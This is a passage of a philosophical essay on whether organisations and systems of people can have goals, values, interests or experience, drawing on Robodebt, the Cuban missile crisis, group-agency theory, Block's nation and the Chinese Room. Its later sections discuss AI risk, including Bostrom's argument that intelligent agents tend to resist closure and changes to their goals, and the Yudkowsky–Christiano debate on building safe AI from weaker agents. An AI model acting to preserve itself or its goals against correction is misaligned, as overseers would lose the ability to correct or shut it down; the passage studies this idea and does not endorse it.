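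The program gives the organisation no goal, yet the organisation still produces a steady stream of decisions. An observer who read the minutes and inferred that the university was pursuing a building plan would be wrong. But the simulation can't show how many real universities work like this. Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts also argued in 2001 that it was a poor model of the theory it was meant to represent. Its decision-makers all follow the same rule, so they tend to move together from choice to choice, unlike people who wander in and out of meetings.

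In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev eventually withdrew the missiles. The political scientist Graham Allison explained these events in three ways in *Essence of Decision* (1971).

His first explanation treats each state as one rational actor. The Soviet Union might have sent the missiles to catch up with American nuclear forces, and the United States chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an air strike. This explains the main moves well, but not some of the details. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but its construction teams then built the sites in the same pattern as those at home and failed to camouflage them.

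Allison's second explanation is based on organisational routines. The people who shipped the missiles were used to working in secret, but those who built the sites usually did so inside the Soviet Union, where they had less need to hide them. His third is based on bargaining among officials. The CIA and the US Air Force argued over who should fly the spy plane, which helped to delay the flight, and Kennedy's advisers disagreed about bombing the sites before he settled on the blockade. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that such bargaining matters less than it seems, because a president chooses his advisers and decides whom to listen to.

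Only the first explanation treats a state as a single agent, and even there a person had chosen the goal, since Khrushchev had pushed for sending the missiles. The visible missile sites come closer to something nobody chose, but they were a by-product of routine, not a goal. An observer who treated the Soviet Union as a single agent that wanted secrecy would have expected camouflage.

### Who understood Robodebt?

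After a public disaster, people often say that nobody understood the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of this claim because a Royal Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents about it and heard from 115 witnesses. The Commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how the scheme worked.

From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients declared each fortnight with the annual income their employers reported to the tax office. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the period and demanded repayment of any benefits that now looked too high. Suppose a student earned $13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Her income averaged $500 a fortnight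 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she might receive a demand to repay benefits for the 13 fortnights in which she had truthfully declared no income.

The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Another department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy, and its staff saw the problem before the scheme began. The table draws on the Commission's overview and on a summary of its report that the Attorney-General's Department wrote and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released.

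| Date | Information | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated by hand | Staff at Human Services |
| Late 2014 | Averaging might be inconsistent with the law | Lawyers and policy staff at Social Services |
| January 2015 | The scheme would need new legislation | Senior officials in both departments |
| February 2015 | The scheme would need new legislation, though the document didn't make the reason obvious | The two ministers responsible |
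| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Social Services |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government |

The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and claimed that the way of assessing income would not change, so most of the ministers who approved it probably didn't know that the scheme would use averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, found that officials had deliberately caused some of this ignorance. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services by telling its officials that the scheme would not use averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary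 at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017.

The two commissions disagree about how far up the hierarchy people knew that the proposal was misleading. According to InQueensland's *Gross betrayal dishonesty and collusion ministers ignored or dismissed robodebt concerns* (2023), the Royal Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew and chose to stay silent. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that neither she nor Scott Morrison, then the minister for Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct. It thought Morrison had probably not noticed that the proposal was misleading. His portfolio alone had submitted 51 proposals that year, and the committee worked mainly from summaries.

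Some of the ignorance was genuine. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed, among other things, the "profound ignorance of social security law" in the branch of Human Services that devised the scheme. In 2014 staff there misread a narrow exception in the law as general permission to average. But Social Services existed partly to correct such mistakes, and its lawyers pointed out the problem. In Robodebt, then, some people concealed what they knew from others.

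Ministers were also open about the scheme's main goal, which was to save money. They expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. It is less likely that anybody wanted to collect false debts. The judge who approved the settlement of a class action against the government found little evidence that ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful. Given a choice between a conspiracy and a blunder, he wrote, "one should usually choose a stuff up". But by 2015 some officials had good reason to expect that averaging would produce many wrong debts.

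The way the scheme survived looks more like the work of an agent. When lawyers objected to averaging, officials removed the word from the proposal. When the Ombudsman asked whether the scheme was legal, they gave him a false account of how Social Services had overcome its doubts. When a tribunal ruled that averages couldn't prove a debt, Human Services corrected the individual cases and carried on. After a woman took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. The responses varied with the obstacles, but for about four years they kept the scheme running.

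No single official directed all of this, so saying "the department was protecting its scheme" is much shorter than recounting what everyone involved did. But each person involved knew which scheme they were defending, and had reasons such as pressure from superiors, the promised savings or fear of exposure. The Australian Government's response to the report quotes the Royal Commissioner's diagnosis of "venality, incompetence and cowardice", which are failings of individuals. The defence ended soon after the Solicitor-General gave his advice. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averages alone, and it later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people.

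### How often did nobody hold the goal?

None of these cases clearly shows an organisation pursuing a goal that no member held. A few leaders chose the polio foundation's new cause and the savings that Robodebt was meant to achieve. The firm's six weeks of stock was a compromise, while Balchen's exclusion and the uncamouflaged missile sites were by-products. The long defence of Robodebt and the caution of Michels's party are harder to classify, because many people contributed to each without a common plan. However, these people generally knew what they were protecting.

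We can't tell from a handful of famous cases how often such goals occur, and researchers' usual methods make them easy to miss. Historians read what people wrote about their intentions, sociologists interview members, and public inquiries look for somebody to hold responsible. If an organisation had a goal that none of its members knew about, they couldn't mention it in a memo or admit it to an inquiry. Researchers would have to find an outcome that the organisation kept restoring, and then show that the people who restored it had neither wanted nor noticed it.

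## Would the system's goals amount to values, interests or experience?

Suppose researchers found that a group of villages keeps its population within what the land can feed, by means that no villager has noticed. They would still need a separate argument for each further claim: that the villages value restraint, that a good harvest is good for the group as a whole, and that the group suffers in a famine. A system with a goal also has values if it can judge whether that goal is worth pursuing. It has interests if things can go well or badly for it. It has experience if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that system, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a table.

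### Judging one's own goals

Pettit uses the term "evaluative control" for the ability to judge one's own desires and revise them. A dog that wants a sausage will take it unless it fears punishment, but a person may decide that the sausage belongs to somebody else, leave it alone, and even try to become less greedy. In the lecture handout *Minds that speak assume responsibility for what they do*, Pettit writes that this control involves the capacity to make value judgements of a kind that other people share and the capacity to act as those judgements require. When we blame a man for taking the sausage, we assume that he had both capacities and so could have left it.

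The grain office has neither, even with the instruction to reverse its price formula. It can change how it fills the store, but not its target of 90 days' supply. If grain started to rot after 60 days, the council could also instruct the clerks to lower the target by ten days whenever a tenth of the grain has rotted. The office would then revise its target, but only to serve a more general goal, such as storing as much grain as will keep, and nothing in its procedures would test whether that goal was worth pursuing.

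Human groups usually get evaluative control from members who look at what the group is doing and object to it. Even if nobody monitors the whole system, people can object to parts of it. A taxpayer can sue over an unfair tax, and a judge can strike it down without knowing what all the ministries are doing. With enough courts, auditors and newspapers, people might criticize many of the system's goals even if no office keeps a list of them.

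This kind of piecemeal review will miss a goal that shows up only in the combined effect of many decisions. When three committees each committed their university to larger classes, none of them made a decision about class sizes that anyone could appeal. Under the "no awareness" condition, even piecemeal review can't examine the goal, because people can't ask whether something is worth pursuing if they don't know that anything is pursuing it. Competition between villages might eliminate a custom that limits the population too harshly, but it would just as surely eliminate a fair custom that left a village too small to defend itself, so the elimination would not be a judgement on the custom.

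### Responsibility and duty

Pettit argued in 2007 that we can hold a group responsible for a choice under three conditions. The group must face options that differ in value, so that it could do something good or bad. It must be able to judge their value, which requires access to the evidence. And it must have enough control to act on that judgement. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, uses a variant of these conditions and thinks some companies and states can meet them. Whether an organisation meets them depends largely on its design. For example, a company could qualify if it had a procedure for checking whether a plan was wrong and dropping it if so.

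List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company that ran it was extremely careless about safety, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List warns that this gap in responsibility doesn't by itself justify blaming the company. If pedestrians cause a stampede by an unforeseeable accident, for example, perhaps nobody is to blame.

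The company has to meet the conditions, and if it had no way of judging its own conduct, it didn't. List suggests that society should refuse to license powerful organisations that fail them, which would have kept such a company from running a ferry. His proposal is hard to apply to a system of institutions that nobody monitors, because there may be no single body to license. Some of the blame might go to founders and regulators who knowingly left the system without oversight, but they too are hard to blame if they didn't know there was a system to oversee.

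Lammer-Heindel (2013), in *How Should We Interpret Institutional Duty-Claims?*, denies that even a well-designed institution has duties in the ordinary sense. When we say that a driver has a duty to compensate his victim, we imply that he can grasp the reasons for paying and act on them, which is why we don't say that toddlers have duties. Lammer-Heindel argues that grasping reasons requires beliefs, that beliefs require consciousness, and that we have no reason to think institutions are conscious, since the minds of the people in them explain everything the institutions do. He therefore interprets "BP has a duty to compensate the victims of its oil spill" as the claim that it would be good if BP paid.

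This translation leaves out the idea that BP owes the victims money. It would also be good if a rich stranger paid them, but the stranger doesn't owe them anything. Lammer-Heindel could answer that BP's directors owe the money, though the ferry case suggests that what individuals owe may not add up to enough. His argument also depends on the premise that beliefs have to be conscious, which List and Pettit reject. If he is right, a system without experience can't have goals either, at least not in the sense that people do.

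### Block's nation

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. On a simple version of this view, pain is whatever state results from injury and makes a creature cry out and avoid the cause. Anything with the right organisation could then feel pain, whatever it is made of.

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block tested this view by imagining that the people of China run the program of a single mind. Each person carries out one step, sending a certain signal whenever certain other signals arrive, and together they control an artificial body by radio. In List's version, each person acts as a neuron. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, so no real nation has enough people, but Block's argument only needs the case to be possible in principle. When the body burns its hand, the signals change as they would in a human brain, and the body pulls its hand away.

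Functionalism seems to imply that the nation now feels pain, in addition to anything its citizens feel. Block thought this absurd. If he was right, two systems can have the same organisation while only one feels anything, so functionalism leaves out experience. John Searle's Chinese Room is a similar argument about understanding.

But the sense of absurdity is weak evidence. The philosopher Bryce Huebner points out that it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bone can be conscious. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, people were much less willing to attribute feelings than intentions to groups, but a later study by Huebner and two colleagues suggested that this reluctance depends partly on culture.

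In Block's case, too, someone who is sure that the nation feels nothing can still accept that it has the goal of keeping the body unharmed. The citizens need not know what their signals are for, so the network meets the "no awareness" condition, yet it protects the body by different means in different circumstances.

### Is the United States conscious?

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014; journal publication 2015), Schwitzgebel defends a conclusion like the one Block thought absurd, but about an actual country. He starts from materialism, the view that people have experiences because of how their matter is organised, not because they have immaterial souls.

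He then assumes that rabbits are conscious, since their brains are a lot like ours. Requiring language for consciousness would rule out human infants as well as rabbits, and it might not rule out the United States, which issues threats and statements through its officials.

The next premise is about aliens who discuss their dreams and feelings with us. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were conscious merely because they had no neurons. A philosopher who says consciousness requires neurons should explain what they contribute to it. Schwitzgebel expects the answer to be something like complex information processing or self-monitoring, which other materials could also support.

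Such aliens might be made of separate parts. Schwitzgebel imagines "supersquids", whose brains are spread over a thousand detachable limbs that exchange light signals as they hunt in different parts of the sea. He also imagines "antheads", which look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. The antheads love Shakespeare, although no single insect knows who he was. If these creatures talk and behave much as we do, gaps between their parts seem a poor reason to deny that they are conscious.

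The philosopher Hilary Putnam had ruled out cases like the antheads by stipulating that a creature that feels pain can't have parts that also feel pain. Block objected with another thought experiment, in which tiny conscious creatures get into your brain and each takes over the work of a neuron. You behave as before and still say that you are conscious, but by Putnam's rule you no longer are.

Schwitzgebel argues that if rabbits are conscious, then a supersquid, his imagined alien with a scattered body, would be conscious even if it were no more intelligent than a rabbit. A scattered group could therefore be conscious without being very intelligent.

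His last premise is that the United States is a group of this kind. He first compares quantities. The brain's 10¹¹ neurons have about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and most of what people see is the result of what other people have done. If only one in 300 of these cells counts as a link between people, the number of links is

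(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸) / 300 = 10¹⁴

Schwitzgebel accepts that a large quantity of information isn't enough for consciousness, since even an enormous download wouldn't be conscious. But he thinks the United States also uses its information to pursue goals and monitor itself, at least as well as a rabbit does. Its army goes around mountains, its Census Bureau counts the population, and its State Department announces its position on foreign affairs.

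This premise is the easiest to doubt. David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities might come mostly from the abilities of its people and very little from the connections between them. The army, for example, avoids the mountain because soldiers can see it. The country would then resemble a mammoth with two people in its hump who discuss where to steer it. Schwitzgebel replies that much of a rabbit's brain works in the same way, as when its visual system detects a snake and passes on the result. His reply shows that clever parts don't prevent a whole from being conscious, but not how much the connections between Americans add, which nobody has measured.

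Schwitzgebel isn't certain of his conclusion either. He says he may instead have challenged materialists to find a plausible test of consciousness that the United States fails, or given them a reason to distrust any theory that claims to cover every possible mind.

### Kammerer's reply

François Kammerer took up the challenge in 2015 with a more careful version of Putnam's rule. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, quotes it in full and answers it. Suppose a whole has an organisation that would normally make it conscious. According to Kammerer, it still isn't conscious if two conditions hold:

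- At least one of its parts has a role that it can perform only by having conscious mental states about the whole.
- The whole would lose the organisation in question if no part performed a role of this kind.

A diplomat, for instance, can't state the American position without thinking about the United States. If nobody could do such jobs, much of the country's apparently intelligent behaviour would stop. The insects in an anthead never think about the anthead, so Kammerer's principle allows antheads to be conscious. It also allows you to stay conscious if there are tiny creatures in your brain.

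If people never think of a group of villages as one thing, their thoughts about it can't be necessary for what it does, so Kammerer's principle gives no reason to deny that the group is conscious. The members' ignorance removes an argument that counts against consciousness in a country with diplomats, but it doesn't make the group conscious.

Schwitzgebel makes a similar point in the first of his three objections. His real thesis was that some actual group of people, or one we could easily arrange, is probably conscious, and Kammerer's principle is compatible with that. The principle may not exclude the United States either. By "the United States" Schwitzgebel means something like all the residents with their computers and perhaps their roads, whereas a citizen thinking about the country may have in mind its government or its land.

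He also objects that the principle makes a group's experience depend on its members' motives. In his example, Leo works for a conscious group and manages the video feeds through which it sees part of an ocean trench. On Monday he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he finds out about it but works as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but he carries on because he doesn't want the group to lose its sight. His thoughts about the group are now necessary for his work, so by Kammerer's principle the group stops seeing the trench. On Thursday he feels better, and the group sees the trench again. The video feeds and the group's behaviour were the same all week.

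Kammerer could say that Leo's thoughts were never strictly necessary, since Leo did the same job without them on Monday. But Kammerer accepts that a system can perform very complex roles without consciousness. So if "necessary" means that nothing could do the job without conscious thoughts about the whole, perhaps no job meets the condition, not even a diplomat's.

Schwitzgebel's remaining objection is that the principle is ad hoc. Kammerer defends it by appealing to simplicity, arguing that we shouldn't ascribe consciousness to a whole if the mental states of its parts already explain what it does. But this reasoning might also rule out human consciousness, since a person's cells could in principle explain everything the person does, and restricting it to groups looks like a way of getting the desired answer. Group-level explanations are also often simpler. Saying that an army landed at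 a certain beach because the beach had the clearest path to the capital is much shorter than listing the motives of every general and private. This supports attributing a goal to the army, but the explanation works just as well if the army feels nothing.

### Agents that feel nothing

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) argues that this is the usual situation, and that groups can be agents without having any experience. He separates experience from awareness. An agent is aware of a fact if it has registered the fact and can use and report it, so the FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence. In another of List's examples, a university can fall asleep when its offices close for the vacation and its servers send automatic replies, and a sudden scandal can wake it up, but none of this shows that the university feels anything.

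We can't settle whether such a system has experience without a principle that connects a system's organisation to experience. A draft by List (2015) considers several candidates. If all agents had experience, thermostats might have it too. If experience required thoughts about one's own mental states, a group with the right procedures could have it, but many animals would not. A principle that required a mammal's brain would exclude groups without explaining what is special about brains. According to global workspace theory, consciousness occurs where a central exchange collects information from specialised parts and distributes it to the rest of the system. List accepts that a group could have such an exchange, but he doubts that the theory explains experience in addition to awareness.

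To assess whether organisations are conscious, the philosopher Christian List relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. It holds that a physical system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information. The human cortex does this through extensive, fast feedback between its parts, and List argues that organisations have nothing comparable. Tononi adds that when one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious. On that view, a company that integrates less information than its employees' brains do would have no experience.

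List calls his argument tentative because integrated information theory is controversial, and the theory has strange consequences. Tononi grants a tiny amount of consciousness to a photodiode, a simple light sensor, although List used the similar case of a thermostat as an objection to another principle. Schwitzgebel points out that a sufficiently large and complicated election might integrate more information than a human brain. Under the theory, one extra postal vote could then end every voter's experience without changing how they behave.

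Other theories of consciousness differ on whether groups could be conscious. If consciousness requires neurons to fire in synchrony, groups don't have it, but if it requires a global workspace, a group could have one. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List rejects group consciousness too quickly even if Tononi is right, because groups can in principle integrate enough information, though their experience would probably be very different from ours. List himself allows that Block's nation might integrate enough if its connections were fast enough. *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, reports that Pettit has endorsed some mild form of group consciousness, though Schwitzgebel finds it unclear exactly what Pettit is committed to.

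List's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that today's companies and states feel anything, but it can't rule out experience in every possible group. His distinction between awareness and experience is more secure, because it doesn't depend on Tononi's theory. For example, we can find out whether a university responds to falling enrolment without knowing whether it feels anything.

### Can a group be harmed?

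Allport's dean thought that a policy could be good for the university without being good for anyone in particular. He might have been right even if the university feels nothing. Lammer-Heindel reports that Peter French held that corporations have an interest in whatever is likely to achieve their established goals. On this view, a thief who empties the grain store harms the grain office as well as the bakers. Trees offer some support for the idea that something can have interests without feelings, since a drought seems bad for a tree even though the tree presumably feels nothing.

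List argues that a group doesn't matter in itself. He considers several tests of whether something deserves moral concern for its own sake. Requiring it to be human would exclude animals, while requiring it only to have goals would include British Petroleum. Requiring it to be able to make moral judgements would include some companies but exclude the great apes. List settles on the capacity for experience, which apes have and companies, he argues, don't. A company can still have a right to own property or sign contracts, but only because this serves people or perhaps animals. Closing it down would be wrong only if it was bad for them.

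French's claim is about what is good for a company, and List's is about whether that good matters morally, so someone could accept both. A gardener, for example, may think that drought harms a weed and still see nothing wrong with letting it die.

Another problem with French's view is that achieving a goal isn't always good for the one who has it. A smoker who finds every shop closed may be better off, and we can say this because we know something about his health and how he will feel. For a group without experience, we have little to go on except its goals and its survival, and these can conflict. The polio vaccine achieved what the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis had worked for but also threatened its existence, so it is unclear whether the vaccine was good for the Foundation. The Anti-Corn Law League suspended its work once it had won, and it seems strange to say that it harmed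 itself by doing so. This suggests that a group's interests lie in its goals rather than its survival. But if frustrating any goal counts as harm, then even a thermostat can be harmed, for example by someone opening a window on a cold day.

### Which claims can stand alone?

Goals can exist without values, as they do in the grain office with its reversible formula and probably in most animals. They can also exist without experience, unless Lammer-Heindel is right that beliefs and desires have to be conscious. If frustrating a system's goals isn't enough to harm it, the system can also have goals without having interests.

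Values require evaluative control, which means judging and revising one's own desires, so a system without goals can't have values. Values may not require experience, because a company could follow a procedure for judging its plans and abandon those that don't pass. Anyone who thinks a judgement has to be conscious will say that only the people carrying out the procedure make judgements.

If rabbits are conscious but don't assess their own desires, experience doesn't require values. It may not require goals either. A creature that could feel pain but do nothing about it would have no goals in the behavioural sense, but its life could still go very badly, so it would also have interests. The only serious doubt left is whether something can have interests without experience, which depends on whether we think anything can be bad for a tree.

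## Could people be assembled into a mindless optimiser?

When people call a bureaucracy or an economy a mindless machine, they roughly mean that it has goals but no values or experience. An optimiser is a process that reliably moves the world towards states that rank high on some measure, whether or not it represents that measure. People can easily form an optimiser, as even the drivers choosing between two roads do. It is harder to say whether people could form one that is as capable as they are but mindless.

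"Mindless" can mean that a system doesn't understand what it is doing, that it feels nothing, or that it can't revise its goals. A system can be mindless in one of these senses but not the others. The inability to revise goals is probably the most dangerous, because a system that can't evaluate whether its goal is worth pursuing may keep pursuing it no matter how much harm results. But philosophers have written most about understanding, often by imagining people who carry out a computer program by hand.

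### A computer in a stadium

In *The Game* (1961), a story by the Soviet physicist Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 young mathematicians sit in blocks on the grass of a stadium. Each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, does a short calculation by rule, and passes on the result. The narrator cuts every number down to its first four digits. In the fourth hour a student from Saratov, dizzy and bored, walks out, and the narrator gives his numbers to the man who was sitting next to her.

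When Professor Zarubin asks the next day, none of the mathematicians knows what they were doing, and none speaks Portuguese. He then reveals that they had translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian by running a program for a computer called the Ural. The Georgian delegation had served as the memory unit and the Russian team as the dictionary. Only the last word came out garbled, because somebody had left early or otherwise broken the rules.

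Zarubin concludes that machines can't think, since 1,400 people did a machine's work without knowing what they were doing. A delegate called Golovin objects that no single neuron has thoughts either, and that a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin replies that the air must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that nobody in the stadium knew about. Golovin gives up too soon, because Zarubin has made the idea sound silly without explaining why the ignorance of the parts should count against a crowd when it doesn't count against a brain.

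The crowd translated the sentence competently, but the goal of translating it was Zarubin's. When the student left, nothing in the stadium detected that the translation was going wrong. The narrator found another way to pass on his numbers only because he had to give them to somebody.

### The man in the room

John Searle's Chinese Room supports a similar conclusion with one person instead of 1,400. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a story in Chinese, a language he doesn't know, and some questions about it. An English rule book tells him which symbols to send out in response to the shapes of the ones he receives. His answers are so good that people outside can't tell them from a native speaker's.

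Searle was arguing against the claim that programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale understood simple stories. In one story, a customer gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Searle argued that he could follow the rules of any such program and still understand nothing, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

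According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man can then leave the room, and the whole system is inside him. He still doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either. Searle added that if inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too.

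Moving the system inside the man doesn't show that he must share all its properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an objection by David Cole in which people ask the room personal questions, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't be true of Searle. If the program could also handle Korean, the Korean answers might describe someone with different memories who denied knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that a mind created by the program would be distinct from the operator's and would get its beliefs and desires from the program. Jack Copeland, another critic, thinks it is an even more obvious mistake to infer that a crowd doesn't understand something because its members don't.

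### Does anything in the room want paperclips?

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a program in ordinary language for a person to carry out. His example played chess, and the operator didn't have to know the game. If an opponent attacks the machine's queen, the operator may move it to safety by writing down a string of symbols, without thinking about the game at all. As with Dennett's chess computer, a spectator can predict such moves better from the goal of winning than from anything the operator wants.

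Suppose the program runs a factory so as to make as many paperclips as possible. The slips that come into the room report prices and stocks of wire, and the slips that go out are orders. When a supplier closes, the man follows the rules and writes symbols that order wire from another, though he has never heard of paperclips. By the thin definition, the man, the rule book and the factory together have the goal of making paperclips, because the records vary with the supply of wire and guide the orders, and the system finds new means when the old ones fail.

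Searle would deny that the factory, or anything in the room, wants paperclips. He discussed a version of his example in which, unknown to the man, some of the symbols come from a robot's camera and his answers move its limbs. The man doesn't intend to move the robot's limbs, and Searle held that the robot doesn't intend anything either. He thought a program's symbols have meaning only for the people who write and use it. On this view, the goal of making paperclips belongs to the factory's designer.

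But the orders would keep going out after the designer's death, as the smuggler's deliveries did. The operator's wishes don't explain them either, since he might even hate paperclips. If he memorises the rules and walks around town buying wire, he follows the rules because he is paid to, but only the program explains why he goes to one supplier and not another.

Searle could still say that wanting something requires a brain or something with the same causal powers. The example can't refute this, but his argument doesn't establish it either. The factory will behave the same way whether or not he is right about the word "want".

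### Any goal with any intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a system clever enough to outwit its suppliers need not realise that endless paperclips are pointless. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so an extremely intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

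David Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis. Hume thought beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, so learning more facts wouldn't by itself give the machine a reason to stop counting. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's theory, though. Even if some beliefs can motivate people without a desire, the machine might have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring them.

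Bostrom's thesis requires only that an agent with such a goal can be good at planning, even if it isn't fully rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would always choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be excellent at planning.

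The thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely, and it doesn't show that a group of people could be an agent of this kind. Bostrom adds that for an agent to have a set of motivations, those motivations may need to be "functionally integrated with the agent's decision-processes". Suppose a charity's charter commits it to helping the poor, but its staff decide everything by a manual that nobody has compared with the charter. Helping the poor is then not the charity's goal in this sense, even if the staff can recite the charter.

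An office of clerks could meet Bostrom's condition. Suppose a card on the wall names a product. One clerk counts how many the factory made last month, a second works out what held up production, and a third buys whatever would remove the obstacle. If somebody replaces "paperclips" on the card with "pins" and the whole office switches to pins, the goal on the card is integrated with the office's decisions, even if no clerk cares about either product.

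Now suppose there is no card, and each desk has its own manual for making paperclips. If one manual were changed, the office might buy wire for paperclips but boxes for pins. It may still make paperclips reliably, but the goal is harder to identify because it is spread across rules that don't adjust to one another. This office is more like the grain office with its fixed formula.

Neither office has a procedure for asking whether its product is worth making. So even if every clerk is thoughtful, both offices are mindless in the sense that they can't revise their goals.

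Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will often share reasons to survive and to keep their goals from changing, because both make them more likely to achieve those goals. More intelligent agents are more likely to recognise these reasons. The clerks' office would resist closure for this reason only if its procedures could register that closure would stop production. The clerks might fight to save the office anyway, as Michels's party officials protected their organisation, but they would do so to keep their jobs.

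### Well-meaning parts

Perhaps the office would do no harm if all the clerks were decent people. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about a version of this idea in 2018. Christiano hoped to build powerful AI safely by combining many weaker agents, each about as trustworthy as a well-meaning person. He had illustrated the idea with people who each work for one day and pass messages by phone, and none of them sees the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

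Yudkowsky argued that good intentions don't automatically pass from the parts to the whole, any more than understanding does. If kind people operate the parts of an enormous computer by hand, their kindness doesn't affect what it computes. Letting them break the rules wouldn't help much, because they can't tell which symbol will lead to harm. His example was a technique for training neural networks that requires an understanding of calculus to use in a design. People who could learn only some algebra in their one day of work couldn't judge whether the system was using the technique for good or evil.

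Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful process. But he thought something in the system has to push towards the harmful result, so he wanted to start with agents that weren't pursuing anything harmful and combine them only in ways that added ability without adding such a push. Yudkowsky doubted that agents combined this way could ever solve really hard problems, unless they were running a program they didn't understand. Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how far people can divide intellectual work into small pieces, and he hoped experiments would settle the question. Ought's experiments with relays of programmers and judges were too small to settle it.

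Christiano's point also applies to ordinary institutions. Suppose a bank employs a thousand honest loan officers. The bank may lend sensibly if each officer just assesses applicants. But if it promotes whoever lends the most, it will gradually fill its senior posts with people optimistic about borrowers, and they will train the next officers. None of them has to be dishonest, and each sees only a few loans go bad. Their honesty protects borrowers from harms that an individual officer can see, but not from the effects of the promotion rule.

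### Companies as slow AIs

In a 2017 talk, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross described companies as very old and very slow artificial intelligences. He compared them to the machine that makes endless paperclips. A company may have another purpose, but it has to make money just as a person has to breathe. Stross thought the resemblance was even closer for groups of industries. Car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together keep expanding the use of cars, although more than a million people die on the roads every year.

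Yudkowsky has argued against comparing companies to superintelligent machines. A company can outperform any individual at work that divides well, such as building thousands of cars, but it may do little better than its best employee at work that doesn't. A huge firm trying to win at the board game Go in 2010 could have hired a strong player, but its other employees would hardly have improved that player's moves. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on their moves with advice from experts.

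Some writers had used the comparison between companies and AI to suggest that technologists who fear AI are really afraid of capitalism without knowing it. Scott Alexander objected in 2018 that extremely smart computers could be dangerous in their own right, whatever one thinks of companies.

Stross and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because Stross was mainly interested in what companies pursue and Yudkowsky in how intelligent they are. If Bostrom is right that goals and intelligence can vary independently, a company could pursue something that none of its members values while being no cleverer than they are. It could still do great damage, because it has more money and staff than any individual.

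But the evidence for Stross's side of the comparison is weak. The growing use of cars, like high housing prices, may simply have several separate causes. If trains became cheaper and more convenient, each industry would defend its own sales, but it isn't clear that the industries together would do more than that to restore the number of cars.

### Races that nobody directs

Competition can also make people worse off without pursuing anything. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander used the name of an ancient god, which he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for situations in which competitors sacrifice something they all value because anyone who holds on to it falls behind. One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm on the lake $1 a month. A filter stops a farm's waste and costs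 $300 a month. If k farms have no filter, then

earnings without a filter = 1,000 − k

earnings with a filter = 700 − k

If everyone has a filter, each farm earns $700. If one owner then switches his off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. However many farms are already polluting, another owner gains $299 by switching off his filter, because he saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste. Once every owner has done this, they all earn nothing.

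The dirty water is a side effect, like the buses' emissions. If an engineer invented a filter that paid for itself, every owner would install one, and nothing would act to make the lake dirty again.

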